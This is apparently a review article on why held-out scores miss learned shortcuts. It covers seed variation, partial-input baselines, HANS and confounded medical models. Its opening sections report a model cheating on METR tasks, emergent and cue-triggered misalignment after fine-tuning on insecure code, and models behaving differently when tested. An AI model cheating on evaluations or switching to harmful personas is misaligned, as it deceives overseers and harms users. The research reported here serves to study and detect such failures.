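The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same in every row. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The first depends on METR having detected the cheating, and missing some of it would have produced a longer horizon.

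These figures are not evidence that the model has cheating as a goal. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so its behaviour in tests may not represent its behaviour in use.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Researchers have also found behaviour in language models that nobody rewarded or demonstrated in training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that users had not asked for and were not warned about. When the models were then asked questions unrelated to programming, they praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

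According to a summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for writing code. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effects, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the insecure code mattered as well as the code itself.

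A held-out set of similar coding tasks would not have shown the effect. It would have measured how often the model wrote insecure code, as it had learned to do, and would have contained no questions about medicine or history. Betley and colleagues found the effect by asking the model about subjects other than coding.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that even such general questions can fail to reveal misalignment. They mixed the insecure code with ordinary, harmless chat, as might happen if some bad examples slipped into a large training set. After fine-tuning, they asked eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to put the answer into a Python string template, which resembled the coding examples. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged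 over the questions and at least three training runs.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Questions alone | Questions with coding template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In this mixture, the format of a request was a cue to whether the response would be harmful, since code requests came with harmful responses and chat came with harmless ones. The templated questions are conflict cases because their content resembles the chat and their format resembles the code. A random held-out part of the mixture would contain many examples of code and chat, but hardly any chat-like questions in a code-like format.

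A second experiment used content as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were misaligned when they told it they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. A third question, about historical guests for a seafood dinner, produced only 1.4%, at most a handful of answers. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

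Dubiński and colleagues found that the pattern also persisted after an attempt to repair the models. They fine-tuned models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the code.

They also retested one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes showed emergent misalignment when the test questions included cues from those requests. The earlier study's negative result therefore depended partly on the questions it used. The stated purpose may still have mattered, since the effect appeared only with the cues.

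These experiments are evidence about conditional behaviour, but only weak evidence about goals. The CoinRun agent moved right in one level after another, so "get to the end" predicted what it would do next. The fine-tuned models gave mostly harmless answers and some misaligned ones, and praising Nazis and giving bad medical advice don't promote any single outcome. Dubiński and colleagues describe the models as having learned personas, characters whose manner and values show in many kinds of answer. They suggest that a cue in the prompt can switch a model from one persona to another. To show that a persona also had a goal, researchers would have to find that its answers consistently promoted the same outcome in new situations.

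They acknowledge that their experiments were small and artificial, but the commercial training of large models also mixes good and bad examples. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which found context-dependent misalignment in a model after it had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its models. This method adds a statement to the training prompt that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as that exploiting the grader is allowed in this task. The aim is to keep the model from learning to behave badly in general.

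In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting removed the misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But repeating the statement used in training in a later prompt could bring them back, and so could a similarly worded statement with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning, which is closer to how companies use the method.

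## Experiments that repeat the same training run

If a model can get the same held-out score by using either a cue or the intended concept, how much it relies on the cue should vary from one training run to the next. Researchers test this by training the same model many times.

Researchers keep the data, architecture and training procedure fixed and change only the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers confirm that the trained models have nearly equal held-out scores, then compare the models on stress tests, each of which checks one behaviour that the developers require.

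A tiny change to a network's starting weights can lead to a model that makes different predictions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, multiplied a single weight of an image network by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 passes through the training data, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images. Two networks trained with entirely different random seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

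### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language network, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

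On 9,815 held-out pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models disagreed on about 680 of these pairs, but each got about the same number of those right, so their scores hardly differed.

The models were then tested on HANS, a stress test that includes cases where cues such as shared words point to the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on these swapped sentences ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best model was only modestly better than chance. On another type of sentence pair, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

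Earlier experiments found similar spreads in scores on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which 50 networks all scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on one of the harder tests ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. MNLI is a more realistic case because nobody designed it to contain a misleading cue.

The best and worst of the 100 models also differ internally. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten models with the highest scores on the shared-word conflict cases and the ten with the lowest. They joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another and tested the combination on ordinary MNLI pairs. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy. Joining models from different groups reduced it significantly if the join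 was in the last quarter of the network.

Ordinary held-out examples can therefore reveal differences between models that score the same on them. But Brown and colleagues used the HANS results to form the two groups. Without a test like HANS, developers who found two groups would not know which one handled sentence structure better.

### Why variation is better evidence than a shared drop

If all 100 models had scored 19% on the swapped sentences, the result would have fit at least two explanations. The sentences might have been too hard for a network of this kind, or the best rule for MNLI might rely on shared words, in which case any model with a high held-out score would make the same mistakes. Under the second explanation, the held-out score would determine how a model behaves on swapped sentences, though not in the way its developers want.

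Two models scored about 84% on the held-out set, but one scored 0% on the swapped sentences and the other scored 66%, so the held-out score did not determine which behaviour training produced. The same data and procedure can therefore produce a model that relies less on shared words and is just as accurate on the held-out set.

The spread also makes it risky to compare two training methods by running each once. Scores on the swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across runs, so the difference between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of about 24 points.

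McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences between runs determine which one training reaches. To reduce this variation, they propose stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. They expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated, because their models all started from the same pretrained weights.

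D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger BERT five times, fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI, and found that both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected results on HANS and other stress tests. They used the same design to study gender stereotypes. On a task that required working out whom a pronoun referred to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5% in every run. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

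### Images, eyes and genes

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. For a more modern comparison, they took BiT, a large network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times. The stress tests used distorted copies of the ImageNet validation images and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

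| Test images | ResNet-50: average | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: average | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

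The larger network, BiT, did much better than ResNet-50 on every test, but its results still varied between runs. They varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images and more on images with changed contrast. All 30 BiT runs started from the same pretrained network, so these figures don't include any variation that pretraining might add.

The effect is weaker on ObjectNet, where the standard deviation for ResNet-50 was only about twice that on ImageNet images from the same categories. It was still larger than random errors would produce (p = 0.002), and two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the matching ImageNet images.

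The medical evidence comes from smaller experiments. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina, using images from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the networks' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more from network to network than on the ordinary test set. Larger random errors were likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the difference was still significant in a statistical test that allowed for this (p = 0.007). For two of the networks, the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well on the familiar cameras, but the quality of the match clearly differed on the new one.

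A similar experiment with ten networks trained to identify skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy seemed to vary between runs for some skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of this. The variation was larger than expected from noise for only one of four skin types, with a p-value of 0.03. If there were no real effect, at least one of four independent tests would give a result this strong about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

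They also built 1,000 genetic scores that predict pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants occur together so often that researchers group them into clusters and use one variant from each. Each score used a different selection of variants, rather than a different seed. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants but varied much more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two results was 0.135, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked in the same order in both groups. A standard method for choosing the variants was slightly better than random choice for the British group and no better for the non-British group.

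In the epidemic model, infinitely many pairs of parameters fit the early case counts, and the starting value of one parameter played the same role as the seed. Forecasters who advise governments narrow down the pairs using outside information, such as data on how the virus develops in patients.

### How much of the variation is real?

Two models can get different test scores by chance, even if they would be equally accurate on an unlimited supply of examples. Jordan separated this noise from real differences by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. The networks' test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points.

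If a network's errors on different images are independent, the errors of 60,000 networks will produce some variation in test scores simply because the test set is finite. Any variation beyond that reflects real differences between networks. For a test set of n examples,

real variance ≈ measured variance − (1/n²) · Σ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the variance between runs in whether the network gets example i wrong. If 30% of networks get an image wrong, for instance, vᵢ is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. By this method, the real standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.033 points. As a check, Jordan split the test set in half. The best quarter of networks on one half beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points.

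This supports the first step of the design, because the true held-out accuracies are even closer together than the measured ones. On shifted data, however, some of the variation is real. Jordan trained 1,000 smaller ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. These differences are small. The best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by about one point on the sketches, whereas the best and worst BERT runs differed by 66 points on the swapped sentences.

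Noise can't explain the result for pixelated images either. With 50,000 test images and an average accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, far below the 2.4 points that D'Amour and colleagues measured.

The noise does weaken another part of their argument. They found little correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy on distorted images. But in Jordan's experiment, measured ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, while true accuracy had one of only 0.034, so differences in true accuracy made up only about 8% of the measured variance. With that much noise, the measured correlation would be at most about 0.29 even if true ImageNet accuracy perfectly determined accuracy on another dataset. Weak correlations among near-identical models therefore don't show that held-out accuracy is uninformative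 when models differ by several points.

Sometimes held-out scores really differ between runs. Jordan fine-tuned the smaller and larger versions of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger. With the larger version, a developer can find a better model by training several and choosing the one with the highest held-out score.

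### Repeated runs of newer language models

Differences in ordinary scores also complicate many recent experiments. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), five fine-tuning runs had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points (a variance of 12.83) on COPA, a test of reasoning about causes. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), most reinforcement learning runs reached a high reward, but in one game two runs earned no more than they would have if both players had always refused to cooperate. Such a failure is visible in the ordinary training score, so it is not a case of underspecification.

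Language models add another source of noise because they choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests, using 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, partly comply or comply changed for 18% to 28% of requests without any retraining. Researchers need several answers to each question before they can attribute a difference to training.

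Some effects of fine-tuning vary in size but not in direction across repeated runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times and averaged the results over two temperature settings. Fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on insecure code, is less consistent across runs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on secure and insecure code, using two seeds for 11 of its 12 open models. Of those 11, two showed the effect clearly with both seeds, three gave inconsistent results and six showed no consistent effect. The inconsistency depends partly on the threshold for statistical significance. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was in the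 same direction in both runs but just missed significance in one (p = 0.051).

There is also evidence that the range of possible outcomes is limited. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to look for models that fit the training data equally well but were better aligned in general. They found no strong examples. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterward. Much of the outcome may therefore depend on the original model, which is the same in every repeated run.

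Repeating a reinforcement learning run has given similar results in some experiments and different results in others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) repeated one run on mathematics and chat, and the two runs differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except one, where they differed by 4.0. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies whether models reason faithfully about when to act. On a measure of behavioural dependence, three runs that rewarded accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three runs with a reward for faithfulness scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards, so a single run of each could have led to the wrong conclusion about which reward worked better.

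A behaviour can vary more between repeated training runs when training does not determine it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, but the share of questions they left without an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy also varied enough that detecting a 3.2-point improvement would have taken about 40 runs of each method.

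Variation may also shrink as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in seed. Late in training, predictions became more alike again among larger models but not among smaller ones. But agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones, and similar predictions on ordinary text don't guarantee similar behaviour on conflict cases.

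### When every run agrees

Models from repeated runs may agree because they all learned the same shortcut, so their agreement does not prove that they learned the intended concept. The 100 BERT models agreed almost perfectly on passive sentences, but none scored above 4% on them. They nearly always answered, wrongly, that "The senators were helped by the managers" implied "The senators helped the managers".

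A developer who looked only for differences between runs would have found nothing wrong with these answers. The same would happen with Colored MNIST, where following colour raises the held-out score, so training favours it in every run. Repeated runs can also agree because they share an architecture or pretrained weights that favour one rule. Changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the data, and the others may behave differently.

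## Audits of datasets and deployed medical systems

If the models from every training run learn the same shortcut, comparing them won't expose it, so developers have to look for cues in the data itself. The cues found in these audits were all accidental. An easy way to look for such cues is the partial-input baseline, in which researchers delete a part of each input that the task should require, such as the picture in a question about a picture, and count how often a model still gives the right answer. If the model does better than chance on the held-out set, the remaining part must contain information about the answer.

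### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

Current models can answer many questions about pictures without seeing them. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of each question and sampled eight answers. Accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a widely used test of expert knowledge. *VMMU* (2025) introduced a Vietnamese benchmark and ran the same check on commercial models. Without the pictures, the models averaged 51.47%, about twice the 25.92% expected from guessing, and Gemini-3-Pro reached 64.01%. Including the pictures raised the average by only about 21 points.

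*MMGist* gives two reasons for such scores. The wording or the answer options may leave only one plausible answer, or the model may already know the fact in question. For example, a question under a diagram of a leaf might ask which gas plants absorb. A model that knows some biology can answer "carbon dioxide" without exploiting a flaw in the wording, but its answer isn't evidence that it can read diagrams.

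*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined how twelve reasoning models succeed when they see only the answer options, without the question. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used shallow tricks, such as picking the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. But they also recalled facts, eliminated options and worked out what the missing question probably was. If the written reasoning reflects how the models chose, a high score on the options alone does not prove that they used a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, therefore also has the model guess the missing question and a second model check the guess.

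Another way to separate general knowledge from cues in a particular benchmark is to train a text-only model on some of the benchmark's questions and test it on the rest, which *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends. The model already has its general knowledge before this training, so an improvement suggests that it learned patterns in the benchmark. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, both of which use questions generated from templates. It gained little on MMMU, although GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the picture. GPT-4o's success there therefore probably owes more to knowledge and general test-taking skill than to patterns specific to MMMU.

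Other benchmarks contain cues unrelated to the subject. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume with a fixed layout. Removing the images barely changed scores on three other tasks, but lowered them by up to 60 points on the tasks that depended most on the images.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) audited benchmarks that test whether a model recognises unanswerable questions. It measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher "unanswerable" score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 50%. On one part of the MM-UPD benchmark, a classifier that used only the question text reached 100%, because the benchmark's designers had made questions unanswerable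 by removing options or using standard templates, which left traces in the text. On part of another benchmark, the images alone were enough to identify unanswerable questions, because covering the relevant content had left visible marks. On a set rebuilt to avoid such cues, text alone gave 48.05% and images alone gave 47.15%.

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem, at least for the cues they test. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that models scored 34 to 61 points lower on its basic questions when the image was missing, and found no sizable group of questions that the models could answer from the text alone.

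### Guessing the label from one sentence

Partial-input baselines became well known through natural language inference, the task in MNLI. The first sentence of each pair is called the premise and the second the hypothesis, and a model should need both to predict the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on the test set of SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, where always choosing the most common label would have given 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

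The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers received a premise (a photo caption in SNLI) and wrote one sentence for each label. To write an implied sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of implication. For a sentence that might or might not be true, they added a detail or a reason, so "tall" and "because" became signs of the neutral label. To contradict a caption, they wrote that nobody was there or that the people were asleep. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because many photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence implied by a caption about two dogs running through a field.

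Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six, their hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always guessing the most common label, by margins from about 4 to 35 points. On the other four, it predicted the most common label every time. The cues differed between datasets. In SNLI, all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions. In a dataset built by automatically replacing words, the replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, and ungrammatical hypotheses were usually not implied by their premises.

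On a third dataset, the model scored 86.57%, higher than the best published result for models that received both sentences (80.6%). Many of the dataset's hypotheses had the form "Mr. Falls was sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can judge these without a premise, because people are sentient and campaigns are not. As with the questions about pictures, the score doesn't show how much of the model's success came from general knowledge and how much from accidents of data collection.

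A successful baseline also does not show that a model given the whole input uses the same cues. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into "Easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three models they tested on the whole input, scored 93.4% on the Easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues.

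The gap is consistent with this, but a model that used only the classifier's cues, in the same way, would get every Hard example wrong. DIIN got most of them right, so it must have used something else too, presumably the premise. Some Hard examples may also be difficult for unrelated reasons, such as doubtful labels. Researchers need conflict cases to find out how much a model relies on a cue.

### A test made of conflict cases

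In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such cases for MNLI. They suspected that models treat a premise as implying any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. Of the 392,702 pairs in the MNLI training set, 2,158 support this rule and 261 contradict it. At that rate, a random held-out set of 9,815 pairs would contain only six or seven that contradict it. A model might not learn much even from the 261 training pairs. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by learning a separate cue about negation.

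Their test, HANS, covers this word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The first narrower rule is that a premise implies any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The second is that a premise implies any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it, then generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each of the 30 templates. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was implausible.

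Four models trained on MNLI scored between 67.0% and 84.1% on the ordinary test. On HANS, they nearly always answered correctly when the premise implied the hypothesis. On most types of conflict case, where the premise did not imply the hypothesis, they scored below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the most accurate on MNLI, scored 39% on one type involving "and" but 0% on sentences that swapped subject and object. BERT's scores came from a single training run, and the later copies varied widely on such swaps.

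Scores this far below chance suggest a systematic rule rather than confusion. McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the sentences were too hard by giving them to people, and crowd workers averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so they were evidently not relying on overlap.

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, the models generally did very well on HANS, though one that ignored word order still failed where order mattered. BERT's MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the ordinary test score barely reflected a large change in how the model handled word order.

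The retrained models may have memorised the templates. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some templates from training, BERT still did well on certain new types of sentence. But it scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply the hypothesis, probably because all the passives left in the added data had the opposite label. BERT seems to have replaced its earlier cue with a new one, the passive voice.

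### Arguments and the word "not"

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found a dataset whose main cues they could balance almost perfectly. Each example has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that link the reason to a conclusion. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the alternative is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

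BERT scored 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for untrained people. This surprised Niven and Kao because the task seems to require knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the examples don't supply. When they trained BERT on the warrants without the argument, it still reached 71%.

The most common cue was "not". Across the whole dataset, exactly one of the two warrants contained "not" in 64% of examples, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those. On the test set, exactly one warrant contained it in 77% of examples, but that warrant was correct in only 52% of those. Choosing the warrant with "not" in these test examples and guessing on the rest would score about 51.5%. BERT must therefore have used other cues too, and Niven and Kao found several, including "is", "do" and pairs of words such as "will not".

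To remove these cues, they added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant about all search engines redirecting to Google becomes correct. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so any rule that uses only the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original examples, averaged 50.4% on the balanced test and reached 53% in its best run.

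Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". They also argue that the cues account for the whole 77%. The best score with the warrants alone was 71%. Adding the reason raised it by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. These gains add up to the remaining six points, but this is weak evidence because it compares the best of several runs and assumes that separate gains can be added. The balanced test is much stronger evidence. If BERT had understood even some of the arguments, it should have scored clearly above 50%, unless the negated claims confused it. Training on negated examples did raise scores above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute this to other cues in combinations of claims and warrants. Contrast sets similarly pair examples that differ slightly but have different answers.

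*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had reported a simpler check. A language model that compared how likely the words of the two warrants were did no better than chance on the test set. The paper took this as support for the view that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". BERT's 71% on the warrants alone suggests otherwise. When a partial-input baseline fails, it shows only that one model found no cue, and a stronger model may still find one.

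### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

The source of a medical image can be a cue to the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

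A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the held-out Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Because it did no worse in Indiana than within either hospital it had trained on, the drop probably wasn't due to Indiana's patients or machines being unfamiliar.

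The score of 0.931 was higher because it also included comparisons between the two hospitals. Suppose a program ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the same share among the other images. When both images in a comparison come from the same hospital, the program is right half the time, so

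AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2.

Given the overall pneumonia rates and the sizes of the two test sets, a is about 92% and b is about 20%, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program, which is a partial-input baseline that uses none of the image.

They then trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Small metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue, but most parts of the image were enough on their own.

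None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues made five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in the pneumonia rate at each hospital. The table compares the resulting AUCs with those the formula above gives for a rule that uses only the hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Hospital alone (calculated) | Network on held-out images from both | Network on Indiana images |
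|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about equally well on the familiar hospitals and in Indiana. The more the rates differed, the higher its held-out score was, and the gap between that score and the Indiana score was significant in all four unequal sets. Different patients or machines in Indiana can't explain this pattern, because the Indiana images were the same in every row. The size of the decline in Indiana is less certain, since only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

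Holding out images from a single hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly. Zech and colleagues later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

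### Other reasons for a lower score

Zech and colleagues also trained networks on each hospital's images separately. The Mount Sinai network's AUC fell by 0.085, from 0.802 on its own held-out images to 0.717 on images from the NIH. A network trained at the NIH scored only 0.750 on NIH images, so those images were probably harder to classify, or their labels less reliable. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 below the NIH network on them, and only that part of the drop suggests that it had learned something peculiar to Mount Sinai.

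In the other direction, the simple drop is too small. The NIH network scored 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, a drop of 0.055, but a network trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there, 0.107 higher than the NIH network. The two training sets differed in size and in the number of pneumonia cases, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of a cue.

The hospitals had different patients and labelling standards. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays came from outpatients. The labelling program at Mount Sinai also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Even a network that recognised pneumonia perfectly would have lost accuracy on labels that followed a different rule.

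A score can also fall when the hospital stays the same. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC fell from 0.76 on one test set to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which continued for almost a year after the first ended. The patients, the disease and its treatment may have changed over that time, so the drop alone is not enough to conclude that the network learned a shortcut.

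The same difficulty arises with the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses electronic health records to warn hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), AUCs in external tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that this version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, while the second version, released in November 2022, is trained on local data.

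The second version has done better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It also reports large differences between institutions, many alerts, and a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). Local training may explain part of the improvement, but the second version also uses a different type of model and a newer definition of sepsis.

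The range from 0.47 to 0.83 shows that a hospital could not rely on another hospital's result, but not what rule the model had learned. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, attributes inconsistent results partly to differences in patients, medical practice, data quality and the definition of sepsis. The scoring method can matter too, for example whether evaluators count each patient once or count every prediction during a stay.

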